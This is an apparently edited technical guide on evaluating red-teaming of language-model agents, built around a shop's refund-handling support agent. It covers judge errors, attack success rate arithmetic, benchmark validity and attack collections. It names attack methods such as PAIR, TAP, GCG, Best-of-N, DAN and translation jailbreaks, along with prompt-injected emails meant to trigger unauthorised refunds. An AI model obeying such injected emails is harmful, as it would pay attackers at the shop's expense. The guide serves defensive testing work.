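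REPRO is vulnerable to this problem because the judge that guided the search also produced the reported success rate. Alotaibi and Ahmed re-scored the successful attacks from two benchmarks with other instructions and found no errors. They also had GPT-4 judge 365 saved replies. GPT-4 accepted 189 and the search's judge accepted 237, so GPT-4 was the stricter of the two, although Alotaibi and Ahmed concluded the opposite. GPT-4 rejected 54 replies that the search's judge had accepted, and accepted only six that it had rejected. GPT-4 may be wrong about some of these, but the disagreements are a good reason to doubt that the true rate is 100%.

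Panfilov and colleagues avoided the problem by scoring the final results with a separate judge that the attackers never saw. The shop can do even better by basing both the reward and the final verdict on the payment record.

### Automation against manual work

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson et al., 2025) is the largest comparison of automated and manual attacks. It analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on 30 challenges in Crucible, an online training ground where users try to extract secrets from LLMs or misuse their tools. Mulla, Dawson and their colleagues all worked at Dreadnode, which runs Crucible and makes automated red-teaming tools, so the company benefits if automation looks effective.

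People who used automation solved 69.5% of the challenges they tried, while those who worked entirely by hand solved 47.6%. Crucible confirms each solution with a signed token, so judge errors are not a concern. The success rate was also higher with automation on 25 of the 30 challenges, although some of those comparisons include only one or two people who used it.

The gap probably overstates what automation adds. Users chose their own method, and those who can write a script may be better attackers. Mulla and colleagues also had to infer who was using automation, partly from the number and speed of requests, so persistent users were more likely to count as automated. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones eight. Of the 347 cases that counted as automated, 187 also included manual sessions. These mixed cases succeeded 63.1% of the time, compared with 76.9% for purely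 automated ones. However, people are more likely to write a script for a hard challenge, which would make automation look less effective.

Successful manual attacks were much faster than automated ones, with a median time of 1.5 minutes compared with 11.6. This is partly because people tend not to write scripts for problems they can solve in two minutes. The study is good evidence that persistence helps. One script extracted hidden data on its 614th attempt, long after most people would have given up. The study is weaker evidence on whether a program can replace a skilled attacker, because people wrote the scripts and often supplied the ideas.

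### Choosing methods for an assessment or a pipeline

For the shop's 20 goals, the costs differ by a factor of about 75. These estimates use the average costs from the studies above, and the shop's agent could be easier or harder to attack:

| Method | Queries for 20 goals | Best use |
|---|---|---|
| Ten static templates | 200 | Every change |
| The same, with five rewritings | 1,200 | Nightly |
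| Crescendo, one ten-turn conversation per goal | 200 or more | Assessment, or a small nightly sample |
| PAIR | about 880 | Nightly or assessment |
| TAP | about 970 | Assessment |
| REPRO | about 3,200 | Assessment |
| PISmith, including training | about 15,200 | Large assessment |

PAIR would take about 20 minutes and PISmith nearly six hours at the speed of Dreadnode's Llama Scout study. GCG would need very few queries, but it makes sense only if the agent runs on an open model or the consultant has spare computing time.

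Static templates also suit a pipeline because they send the same text every time, whereas PAIR and TAP generate different emails on each run. A consultant with two days can accept that variation, because one new way to get $400 out of the agent is a useful finding even if it can't be reproduced on demand.

A trained attacker could serve both purposes. The consultant could train it during the assessment and leave it with the developers, who would then need only one query for each new email. But RL-Hammer's results suggest that it might stop working as soon as the shop changed the agent's model. The nightly success rate would then fall because the attacker was outdated, and the developers could easily conclude that the agent had become safer.

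## How a framework decides that an attack succeeded

A judge can evaluate the support agent's reply or its actions. Most frameworks rely on the reply, because many targets return nothing else. However, two judges often reach different verdicts on the same reply.

### Judges that read the reply

The simplest way to judge an attack is to look for particular words in the model's output. PyRIT's first scorers did this, as Song (2026) explains in *Scoring Scorers*. One scorer might check whether a password appeared, and another whether the reply contained "Sorry". This works for a password, which has only one correct spelling, but a harmful answer can be worded in many ways. Garak's detector for the DAN jailbreak, which asks a model to play a character without rules, looks for the tag "[DAN]". Garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* acknowledges that such detectors miss hits that lack the expected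 pattern, so a model that gives the harmful answer without the tag will pass.

Other text-matching judges look for refusals and count everything else as a success. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested a published list of 37 refusal phrases that includes "never" and "is not". A harmful answer containing either phrase would count as a refusal. One model agreed to a bomb-making request but then supplied a recipe for sauce, which such a judge could easily count as a successful attack.

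Trained classifiers handle new wording better than a list of phrases does, but they learn specific categories, such as violence or hate, and can miss harms outside them. OpenAI's Moderation classifier has no category for misinformation, so it missed many fake news stories in tests by Wan and colleagues. It also checks only the reply, not the request, and it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs.

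A language model can judge a reply against a written rubric, such as "answer true if the agent agreed to refund more than $100". PyRIT moved to such judges because text matching couldn't handle complex attacks, but Song reports that the team saw them flag off-topic replies as harmful and miss harmful content behind polite disclaimers. A false alarm is especially damaging in a multi-turn attack, because PyRIT stops as soon as the scorer returns "true". If the scorer wrongly returns "true" at the second message, the tester never learns whether the sixth would have worked.

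To measure these errors, the PyRIT team collected several hundred replies and had people grade them. For one scorer, Microsoft lists a precision of 79% (the share of its "true" verdicts that were right) and a recall of 94% (the share of real successes it caught). That means the scorer wrongly counted 46 of 189 failed attacks as successes and missed 11 of 187 successful ones.

### Checking what happened

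AgentDojo, a test bed for agents (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), checks the outcome of each attack. It simulates an office workspace, a Slack chat, a travel agency and a bank, each with working tools. The first version had 629 security tests, each pairing a user's task with an attacker's goal. Every goal comes with a security function, which is code that checks whether the attacker achieved it. If the goal is to steal money, for instance, the function can look for a transfer to the attacker's account.

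Debenedetti and colleagues decided against using a language model as the judge because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge. The shop's judge would face the same risk whenever the agent's reply quoted the hostile email.

An outcome check can still test for the wrong thing. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes an AgentDojo test that counts an attack as successful once the agent calls the tool for inviting someone to Slack, even if a security policy then blocks the invitation. *Render Before Reading* (2026) points out that AgentDojo's strict check counts an attack as a failure if the hijacked agent tries to send the attacker money but enters the wrong account.

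The shop would have this problem as soon as it made the payment tool reject refunds above $100. If an agent obeyed a hostile email and tried to refund $400, the tool would block the payment, and the agent would pass a test that checked only the payment record. The money would be safe, but the agent would still have followed an attacker's instructions. It therefore makes sense to record attempted and completed refunds separately.

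Checks on whether the agent completed the user's own task can be just as brittle. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, found an AgentDojo task in which the agent had to send someone a summary. The check required exactly one new message in that person's inbox, so an agent that sent the right summary and a second message failed. After they repaired checks like this one and moved injections that had overwritten information the agent needed, the share of tasks that GPT-4o completed under attack rose from 61% to 72%.

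Bhagwatkar and colleagues found a bigger error in another benchmark, Agent Security Bench. The benchmark added the attacker's tools to the set that the agent had chosen for each step, then counted any use of those tools as a successful attack. When they let the agent choose its own tools, the attack success rate fell from more than 70% to 9.25%. The original check had correctly detected that the tools ran, but in most cases they ran because the benchmark had added them, not because of the injection.

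### Fujitsu's test of garak's judges

After comparing four scanners, Fujitsu's researchers examined garak more closely in *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026). They ran 25 categories of attack against Mistral Small, Command A and GPT-5-mini, scanning each model three times with up to 100 prompts per category, and collected about 23,000 responses. They then had the same responses judged twice, once by garak's default judges, which mostly follow fixed rules, and once by Grok 4.1, a language model with a general rubric for attack success.

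The disagreement rate is the share of responses on which the two judges differ:

*D* = (1/*N*) Σ **1**[*E*₁(*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ) ≠ *E*₂(*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ)]

Here *N* is the number of responses, *x*ᵢ is a prompt, *y*ᵢ is the target's response, and *E*₁ and *E*₂ are the two judges' verdicts. **1**[…] equals 1 if the verdicts differ and 0 if they match. If two judges disagree about 12 of the support agent's 200 replies, *D* is 6%. *D* can be high even when the judges' ASRs are the same. For example, if each judge counted ten successes among the 200 replies but they chose entirely different ones, each ASR would be 5% and *D* would be 10%.

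*D* exceeded 5% in 22 of the 25 categories and 50% in six. The lowest rate was 1.3% and the highest 97%.

Because *D* doesn't reveal which judge is right, Erez and colleagues used a third model, GPT-5.2, as a reference. It worked through each case step by step without seeing the other verdicts. Across the 22 categories with a *D* above 5%, garak's default judges matched the reference 72% of the time and Grok matched it 89% of the time. The averages hide large differences between categories, as this selection shows:

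| Category | Default judge | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading (going along with false claims) | 2.0% | 93.7% |
| MalwareGen (writing malware) | 20.7% | 95.3% |
| Divergence | 37.0% | 100.0% |
| Topic (engaging with controversial subjects) | 51.2% | 59.5% |
| TAP | 82.1% | 74.6% |
| Leak Replay (reproducing training text) | 88.0% | 79.0% |

An accuracy of 2% is too low to be chance, since random guessing would get about half the cases right. The default judge for Misleading was probably applying a different criterion from the reference, or even the opposite one. Without the three worst categories, the default judges average 81% and Grok 88%, so most of the overall gap comes from a few very inaccurate judges.

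The default judges did better in four categories. The difference was only 0.3 points in ANSI Escape, which tests for terminal control codes, and about two points in the spam and antivirus tests. The advantage was clearer in TAP and Leak Replay. A fixed rule probably works well for leaked text because the tester already knows which words to look for.

Neither judge did well on Topic. A better judge might not help, because Erez and colleagues suggest that low scores from both may mean the definition of success is unclear, in which case the attack itself needs to be rewritten or removed.

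### What better judging costs

Erez and colleagues also replaced the default judges one category at a time, starting where Grok offered the largest gain:

| Judges replaced | Accuracy | Added cost per scan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | $0 |
| The first few | 81.9% | $0.15 |
| The next group as well | 88.6% | $1.66 |
| 17 | 89.9% | Not stated |
| All 22 | 89.3% | $5.25 |

Replacing the default judge in 17 categories gave better results than replacing it in all 22, because the default judge was better in four of the other five. In the fifth, both judges were right about 99% of the time.

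The full replacement costs little compared with a consultant's time, and the scan itself cost less than $15. But using the full replacement in a nightly scan would cost about $1,900 a year, compared with about $600 for the $1.66 version. Much of the cost comes from long prompts. One category, Latent Injection, accounted for 47% of the text Grok processed, or roughly $2.50 per scan, but Grok improved accuracy there by only two points. A majority vote of three judges, Grok, GPT-4o and Phi-4, scored 88%, slightly below Grok alone.

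The main weakness of the study is that "accuracy" means agreement with another language model, GPT-5.2. Grok and GPT-5.2 may misread an ambiguous reply in the same way. To check GPT-5.2's labels, the first author labelled 200 responses by hand, and GPT-5.2 agreed on 93% of them. Ten of its 14 errors were false alarms. If the same error rate holds across the study and every error favoured Grok, the true scores would be about 79% and 82%, and Grok would still be barely ahead. The results for single categories are much less reliable, because 200 labels across 25 categories average only eight per category.

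Garak has also changed since the tested version, 0.13.2. According to AppSec Santa, version 0.15.0 added a trained refusal detector. The comparison is worth repeating before deciding which judges to replace in a current release.

### How attacks unsettle a judge

A judge that does well on ordinary replies may do badly on replies from a model under attack. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a paper from the ICML machine learning conference, tests this with 6,642 human labels. The researchers sent 100 harmful requests to four open models, both as written and using PAIR, two versions of GCG, and Best-of-N, which tries up to 10,000 versions of a prompt with random changes to its characters. People then graded the replies from 1 (harmless) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or more counting as harmful.

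On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four published judges averaged less than 60% accuracy, where guessing would score 50%. The paper describes three shifts away from the data on which such judges are usually validated:

- **The attack.** Hostile prompts can produce distorted text that looks unlike an ordinary harmful answer.
- **The target model.** On plain requests, one judge was right about 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies and 58% of Gemma 27B's.
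- **The type of harm.** Subtle propaganda, for example, may be harder to recognise than explicit violence.

The shifts also interact, so a judge may score an attack accurately on one model but not on another. Neither changing the cutoff nor averaging the judges' scores fixed the problem. On some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously but were mostly wrong.

The "coin flip" description applies to difficult cases, not to judging in general. The researchers labelled only replies that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful, which left out the many plain refusals that almost any judge gets right. The four judges also date from 2024 or earlier. This probably explains much of the gap between these results and Grok's 89%.

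An attack success rate (ASR) counts the replies that the judge flags, but people considered only 1,437 of the flagged replies, or 22%, to be harmful. The researchers corrected each attack's ASR by multiplying it by the judge's precision for that attack, which is the share of flagged replies that people also considered harmful. At a precision of 22%, a reported ASR of 80% would fall to about 18%. In one comparison, the correction moved Best-of-N from the highest ASR to the lowest. The correction can only lower the rate, since it doesn't add back successes that the judge missed.

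Best-of-N is affected most because its long searches produce so many false successes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged replies for each goal instead of stopping at the first. If each flagged reply independently had a 22% chance of being harmful, a tester would need ten to be 90% sure that at least one was. PyRIT stops at the first "true", which is therefore risky unless somebody reads the reply.

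### Where the line falls

Some disagreements are about what should count as harm. Of the 76 red-teaming papers Wan and colleagues reviewed, only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Many of the rest took a definition from earlier work or left it to the judging model.

The team then ran eight judges on the same 1,040 responses to GCG attacks, half from Llama 2 and half from Llama 3. One judge matched refusal phrases, three were classifiers, and four were GPT-4o with different prompts. The 520 Llama 3 responses produced both the lowest attack success rate, 1.9% with the HarmBench classifier, and the highest, 7.7% with OpenAI Moderation. A human annotator put the rate at 5.0%.

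These two judges even ranked the two models' safety in opposite order. HarmBench's attack success rate was higher for Llama 2 and Moderation's was higher for Llama 3, although the human labels showed little difference. HarmBench missed 14 successful misinformation requests to Llama 3, and Moderation flagged dozens of Llama 3's refusals.

A judge can also produce a plausible ASR while misjudging individual responses. Over both models, Moderation's ASR was 5.6%, close to the human figure of 4.6%. But it caught only 13 of the 48 successes the annotator found, and it flagged 45 responses the annotator had judged unsuccessful.

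The attack success rate (ASR) also depends on the score cutoff for success. One GPT-4o judge rated harm from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 or more as successes gave an ASR of 4.6%, while counting only scores of 5 gave 1.3%. Another judge, which used a 0–10 scale, was much less sensitive to the cutoff because most of its scores were near 0 or 10.

The human labels also depend on how success is defined. One annotator, the first author, labelled all 1,040 responses. For dangerous requests, such as those about weapons, an attack succeeded if the model agreed and gave steps, even if the steps wouldn't work. For fake news, the result had to be plausible enough to cause harm, so a story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear didn't count. The annotators for *A Coin Flip for Safety* looked mainly at whether the model complied, so they might well have counted that story as a success.

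Changing the judge affected the small differences between models, but large differences remained. A second attack, which alters an open model's internals to stop it refusing, beat GCG by at least 58 points under every judge.

### When nobody reads the hits

A judge that suits a consultant can be useless in a pipeline. Suppose the shop runs its 120 tests and two attacks succeed. If the judge raises false alarms as often as Microsoft's scorer did on its test set, it would flag about 29 of the 118 failed attacks as successes. The consultant could dismiss those in half an hour, but a gate that acted on the verdicts would block every change. Microsoft's labelled replies may be harder to judge than an agent's routine refusals, so the shop could see fewer false alarms. It should measure the false-alarm rate on its own agent's replies before letting the judge block changes.

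Missed attacks are the greater danger for the consultant because they don't appear in the log of hits. A judge that is lenient about what counts as a successful attack is therefore a good choice, and garak users can look up the measured precision and recall of many detectors before a scan. The consultant should also read a random sample of the replies the judge marked as safe. Finding no missed attacks in a sample of 100 doesn't prove there are none, and a scan of 20,000 replies could still contain several hundred. If the purpose is to compare two models, Wan and colleagues recommend considering more than one judge to see whether the conclusion holds.

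Pipelines have the added problem that a judge may be inconsistent. In *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026), language models changed their verdicts on 4.0% to 8.6% of cases when given exactly the same material again. Those cases weren't agent transcripts, but at that rate five to ten of the shop's 120 verdicts would change even if the agent did not. Those changes alone could determine whether a gate that allows three failures passes or blocks a build.

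Rubinlake's *Garak Assess* repeats the advice of garak's makers that a person should review each hit before it blocks a release. This is practical for a major release but not for ten changes a week. For routine changes, the shop can base the automatic check on its record of attempted and completed refunds, and have a language model send doubtful replies to a person without stopping the build.

The judge needs version control as much as the agent does. PyRIT gives each scoring setup an identifier based on details such as its model, instructions and rubric, so that Song and colleagues can tell whether a change to a scorer improved it. The shop could store the same details with every result. When it upgrades the judge's model, it should run the old and new judges on last month's saved replies. If the new judge finds twice as many failures in the same replies, a jump in tonight's failure rate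 is probably due to the judge rather than the agent.

A framework can also include a few replies in every run for which the correct verdict is already known. One might apologise at length and then confirm a $400 refund, and another might mention $400 but refuse the refund. If the judge misclassifies either reply, the run should end in an error, and a developer should check the judge before changing the agent's prompt.

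## When attack success rates can be compared

The same 200 attack emails can give an attack success rate (ASR) of 3% if developers measure the share of emails that succeed, or 15% if a consultant measures the share of goals reached. A reader who saw only the percentages might conclude that the consultant was the better attacker.

### What a rate estimates

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set out when such comparisons make sense. The team, all at Microsoft, treats an ASR as an estimate, much as the survival rate in a drug trial is an estimate for patients outside the trial. An ASR estimates the probability that an attack succeeds under a particular threat model, which has three parts:

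- success criteria, which define what counts as undesirable behaviour
- a distribution of goals, meaning what attackers want and how often they want it
- conditions, such as the attacker's access, knowledge and number of attempts

The shop's threat model might count any refund above $100 as a success, cover a mix of refund fraud and snooping on other customers' orders, and allow an attacker who can't see the agent's instructions ten emails per goal.

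Two ASRs are comparable if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing, which Chouldechova and colleagues call conceptual coherence, and each ASR is a valid measurement of its probability. A trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would lack conceptual coherence, no matter how many patients it enrolled.

Mistakes like this are common in red teaming, partly because the same label can refer to different quantities. Suppose five email templates each achieve four of the shop's 20 goals, with no overlap. Together they achieve 100% of the goals, but the best single template achieves only 20%. Researchers have reported both kinds of figure as "Top-1" ASR.

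Comparisons between types of harm are also risky. If a model has a higher attack success rate for hate speech than for crime, the hate speech prompts may simply have been stronger attacks. The comparison would mean more if both sets of prompts came from real user requests.

### More attempts, higher rates

Suppose each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, so *K* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*K*. The best-of-*K* rate, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts, is therefore

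1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p* = 0.01, the one-shot success rate (one attempt per goal) is 1%. With 392 attempts per goal, the same attack has a 98% success rate.

The number 392 comes from a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues on Generation Exploitation, a method that varies the model's settings but not the harmful request. One setting is temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. They collected eight responses with each of 49 combinations of settings, or 392 per request. On Llama 2 13B Chat, they reported an ASR of 89%, compared with 31% for GCG, which searches for a string of text to add to the request. But GCG's figure came from a single response per request, using the final string from 500 rounds of search. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would have tried 392 of GCG's 500 strings.

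A rerun of Generation Exploitation sampled 49 responses at every setting. The one-shot rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the best-of-49 rate climbed as temperature rose. Higher temperatures made some requests less likely to succeed but gave a small chance to others that had almost none. For example, two requests with success rates of 40% and 0% average 20%, the same as two requests at 20% each. After 49 attempts at each request, however, only one request in the first pair will almost certainly have succeeded at least once, compared with both in the second.

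Repeating a plain request many times can look like a powerful attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, at a very high temperature, and got at least one apparent success for 83% of them. When Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods, the best scored 88% on the same model with about 50 attempts, and most scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap means little. Anyone who reports how often a new jailbreak succeeds at least once in 50 attempts should show that it beats sending the plain request 50 times.

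Some of the increase in success rate from repeating attempts is probably judge error. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) repeated 50 unmodified requests 100 times each on Llama 2 7B at an ordinary temperature. None of the requests had succeeded on the first attempt in their main test. After 100 attempts, the success rate was 100% when judged with a list of refusal phrases, 80% with a trained classifier and 50% with a language model using a rubric. One of the researchers read the responses informally and put the rate at about 42%. Repetition still found many real failures that a single attempt had missed.

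The best-of-*K* formula overestimates the success rate when *p* is an average over goals with different chances of success. If each of the shop's 20 goals has a 5% chance of success, ten attempts at each should achieve about 40% of them. If attempts at one goal always succeed and attempts at the other 19 always fail, the average is still 5%, but ten attempts at each achieve only 5% of the goals.

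Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, allow for this by fitting a curve to the way *p* varies between goals. They then use a measured best-of-*n* rate to predict the rate for a larger number of attempts, *N*:

ASR*ₙ*₍larger₎ ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR*ₙ*)(*n*/*N*)^*a*

The left-hand side is the predicted rate after *N* attempts, ASR*ₙ* is the measured rate after *n*, and *a* is smaller when more of the goals are nearly impossible. If an attack succeeds on 40% of goals in 100 attempts and *a* is 0.3, the formula predicts about 70% in 1,000. In tests by Feng and colleagues, predictions from 100 attempts to 1,000 were off by less than two percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a simpler method. The prediction applies only to the same attacker, target, judge and kind of goals, and any mistakes by the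 judge in the measured rate carry over into it.

Because attacks improve at different speeds, the number of attempts can decide which one looks better. On GPT-4.1-mini, Feng and colleagues found that making random changes to the prompt was less effective than another method, ADV-LLM, on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the 15th. Nguyen and colleagues reversed a ranking on the open model Vicuna by changing the limits on two attacks, a nested science-fiction story called DeepInception and a method that repeatedly rewrites the request:

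| Limits | DeepInception | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 32% (one response) | 64% (up to 25 responses) |
| Revised | 66% (five responses) | 16% (up to five responses) |

The revised test also reduced the rewriting method's starting points from five to one, so the change may not be due entirely to the number of responses. *Fair ASR* (2026) proposes comparing attacks at the same number of calls to the target. This is a sensible default for the shop, whose agent may limit how many emails it accepts, but it doesn't count other resources, such as the computation GCG needs on an open model.

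### How judge error changes the rate

Let *α* be the true success rate. The judge's true positive rate (TPR), also called recall, is the share of successful attacks that it counts as successes. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. The reported rate includes both kinds, so on average

ASR = TPR × *α* + FPR × (1 − *α*)

Suppose 2% of the attacks in the shop's nightly run actually succeed, and the judge has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.05. The expected ASR is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98 = 0.067, or 6.7%. Out of 1,200 tests, the judge would label about 80 as successes, and about 59 of those, or three in four, would be false, even though the judge is right about 95% of the time. If the true rate doubled to 4%, the ASR would rise only to 8.4%, and the developers might not notice.

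*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows that false positives dominate the error when violations are rare. In the shop's case, the reported rate would still be 6.9% if the judge caught every real success, but halving its false positives would lower the rate to about 4%. Each further attempt at a goal is also another chance for a false positive.

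Rearranging the formula gives an estimate of the true rate:

*α* = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For the nightly run, this is (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.9 − 0.05) = 0.02, the correct answer. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) credits the correction to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. The corrected rate is unbiased if the judge's error rates are known exactly, but in practice testers have to estimate them from human-labelled replies.

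That estimate can be very uncertain. If the developers label 100 failed attacks and find five false alarms, the true FPR could plausibly be from 1.6% to 11%. The corrected success rate would be nearly 6% at an FPR of 1.6% and negative at any FPR above 6.7%. The developers would need many more labels to learn much from the correction about an agent that rarely fails.

The correction also requires a judge that is better than guessing, with a TPR above its FPR, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes. When the two are close, the formula divides by a number near zero and the result becomes unstable, according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026). Using one set of labels to correct results for several models assumes that the judge makes the same errors on each. If the judge reports no successes, the correction can't put a limit on the true rate.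 *Catching One in Five* (2026), which covers agents that handle transactions, concludes that only independent data, such as human labels, can do that.

### Equally safe systems with different scores

A judge can be equally accurate on two systems and still make one look safer. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, half of all attacks succeed on each system and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. The error rates below are the ones that produce their figures:

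| | True success rate | TPR | FPR | Reported ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 50% | 76% | 16% | 46% |
| System B | 50% | 90% | 30% | 60% |

The judge misses more successful attacks on system A and counts more failed attacks as successes on system B. These errors would probably lead a buyer to choose A even if it is no safer than B.

Real results can depend just as heavily on the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues cite tests by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which a rule-based judge gave an attack success rate of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the order reversed, with 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

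Judge error can also vary between attacks. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Its ASR, averaged over three models, was the highest of eight attacks (96.0%) when any reply without a refusal phrase counted as a success, and the lowest (2.7%) when a language model judged the replies with a rubric. They read 50 of Vicuna's replies and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, which did not help the attacker but contained no refusal. Testers therefore need to measure the judge's errors separately for each target and each attack.

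### Test prompts that break no rule

An ASR can also be invalid because it counts acceptable answers as successful attacks. Chu and colleagues wrote the 160 requests that Chouldechova and colleagues repeated, and meant them to violate 16 kinds of rule in AI companies' usage policies. One request in the adult content category asks for tips on using adult dating apps, and another asks how the paid subscription model of adult websites works. Any reasonable reading of the policies would allow a model to answer both.

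Chu and colleagues reported an attack success rate above 80% for political activities on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's ban on such uses. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten political requests with the policy and found that complying with one would clearly violate it, complying with two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. Many of the requests ask whether the model *can* do something, such as write policy proposals for a candidate, but give too little detail for it to do so. Llama 3 responded to the policy proposal request by asking for more information.

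This also affects the 83% result for plain repetition. It shows how much repetition can raise a reported rate, but not how often repetition gets Llama 2 to give dangerous help, because some of the requests were harmless.

The shop could make the same mistake by asking its agent, "Can you refund more than $100?" An agent that replies "Yes, with a manager's approval" has followed the rules. Before adding a test, the developers should write down a response that would count as a failure and ask whoever is responsible for the refund policy whether that response breaks a rule.

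### What standard benchmarks settle

Two benchmarks from 2024 made jailbreak results easier to compare. HarmBench provided a common framework for testing automated attacks and models' refusals, with specialised classifiers as judges. JailbreakBench specified a fixed set of harmful behaviours, standard threat models and evaluation settings, and made the attacks public, according to Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*.

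Even in a standard test, the judge's error rates can differ between the results being compared. *HarmBench* found that ASR fell as models wrote longer responses, and recommended fixing the length. Chouldechova and colleagues suspect the judge caused this drop, since adding text to a harmful answer rarely makes it harmless. Attacks tested with the same prompts and judge may also get different numbers of attempts. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) describes a newer framework that makes this easier to control, with a setting for attempts per request. The framework also records the configuration and cost of each run.

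The MLCommons benchmark, from October 2026, compares each model's responses to harmful requests as written with its responses to the same requests rewritten as jailbreaks. Maple and colleagues tested eight open models on 264 requests and judged both sets of responses by the same standard. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65% with jailbreaks. They call this difference of 7.57 percentage points the Resilience Gap.

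A small gap doesn't always mean a model is robust. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe responses to the jailbreaks than to the plain requests. They may have recognised the form of a jailbreak and refused it, or failed to understand the disguised request. The 11.08% also depends on how Maple and colleagues chose the requests. They kept only requests that had drawn unsafe responses from at least two of 12 models, then favoured those that most models had handled safely.

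Maple and colleagues keep the attacks secret so that developers can't train models to pass the test. They also withhold each model's results for individual types of harm, because the judge's error rate is still above their target and they can't yet give proper margins of error. This seems right, and few publishers of ASRs are as strict. They couldn't reproduce some of the success rates from the original attack papers, partly because the papers defined success differently. The benchmark covers only single text messages to models without tools, so the shop can't use it to predict whether an email will get its agent to issue a refund.

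### When one success is enough

Many red teams don't need a rate. If the consultant gets the agent to pay $400 once, the shop knows it can happen and can start fixing it. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this use of red teaming as an "existence proof" and limit their criticism to rates that people might compare.

A single success is much weaker evidence about how often attacks work. Suppose the shop wants to know whether the true rate is 1% or 0.5%, and one of 520 independent attacks succeeds. That result is about seven times as likely at 0.5% as at 1%, because a 1% rate would produce about five successes on average. Zero successes would be about 14 times as likely at the lower rate. These figures use the method in Kaur (2026), *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, which compares a result's probability under two assumptions about the system.

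Kaur, who works at a security company's research lab, applies the same method to adaptive attacks that find nothing. If a campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe agents and 10% of acceptable ones, it is nine times as likely to fail against an acceptable agent as against an unsafe one. If it would also succeed against 85% of acceptable agents, it is only 1.5 times as likely to fail against an acceptable one. The consultant can estimate how often a campaign detects a real fault by running it several times on a copy of the agent with a known fault. Each campaign counts as one trial, even if it sends 100 emails, because each email depends on the replies to earlier ones.

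### What a usable report must state

Before comparing two rates, a reader needs at least six pieces of information. The shop's report might give them like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Goals | 20, written from the refund and privacy policies, with a definition of success for each |
| Attempts | Ten emails per goal, without stopping early; 3% of emails and 15% of goals succeeded |
| Query budget | 200 emails to the agent and 200 calls to the attacking model |
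| Settings | Versions of the agent and its model, temperature, instructions and available tools |
| Judge | Payment records for refunds; a language model for other goals, with its version, prompt and cutoff |
| Judge error | TPR and FPR on replies labelled by hand, for each target and attack |

Nguyen and colleagues also recommend reporting how often the unmodified requests succeed with the same settings and number of attempts. The report should state whether the same judge guided the attack.

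Leaving out the unit can make a result impossible to interpret. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's report on Claude 2, in which four of 328 prompts led to harmful responses. Anthropic had collected five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but didn't report how many were harmful. Readers can calculate the share of prompts that led to a harmful response, but not the share of responses that were harmful, which is closer to what a user would experience.

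The shop should also record every attempt in order, including the failures. Another tester could then calculate the one-shot rate, count only the first five attempts, or apply a different judge without sending the agent another email. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because earlier researchers hadn't saved detailed enough data.

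## How attack collections are kept varied and current

Suppose 6% of the shop's attack emails work this year and 2% of the same emails work next year. The agent may have become harder to attack in general, or only harder to attack with these emails. Careful reporting can't show which, so the shop has to try attacks that are new to the agent and its developers.

### Why old attacks stop working

Once an attack is public, developers can train their models to resist it. Maple and colleagues point out that a model trained this way may reject anything that looks like a jailbreak, even when the request inside is harmless. They also warn that developers can optimise against a public judge as well as public prompts.

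The target changes too. Last year the shop's agent read only the text of emails, and now it also opens attachments, looks at photographs of broken lamps and issues store credit. Last year's attack emails test none of these abilities, so their success rate could stay at 2% while they cover a shrinking share of what the agent does.

A suite used as a gate also loses value as developers tune the agent to it. And if they try 20 versions of the agent's prompt in a year, some of those that pass will have done so by chance.

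*JailMeter* (2026) measured the decline by rerunning 11 published jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models with a single judge. Success rates were generally lower on newer models, most clearly within each family. But several methods did much worse than their original papers reported, partly because the stricter judge rejected answers that had drifted from the harmful request. Some small models resisted only because they couldn't follow the attack's instructions.

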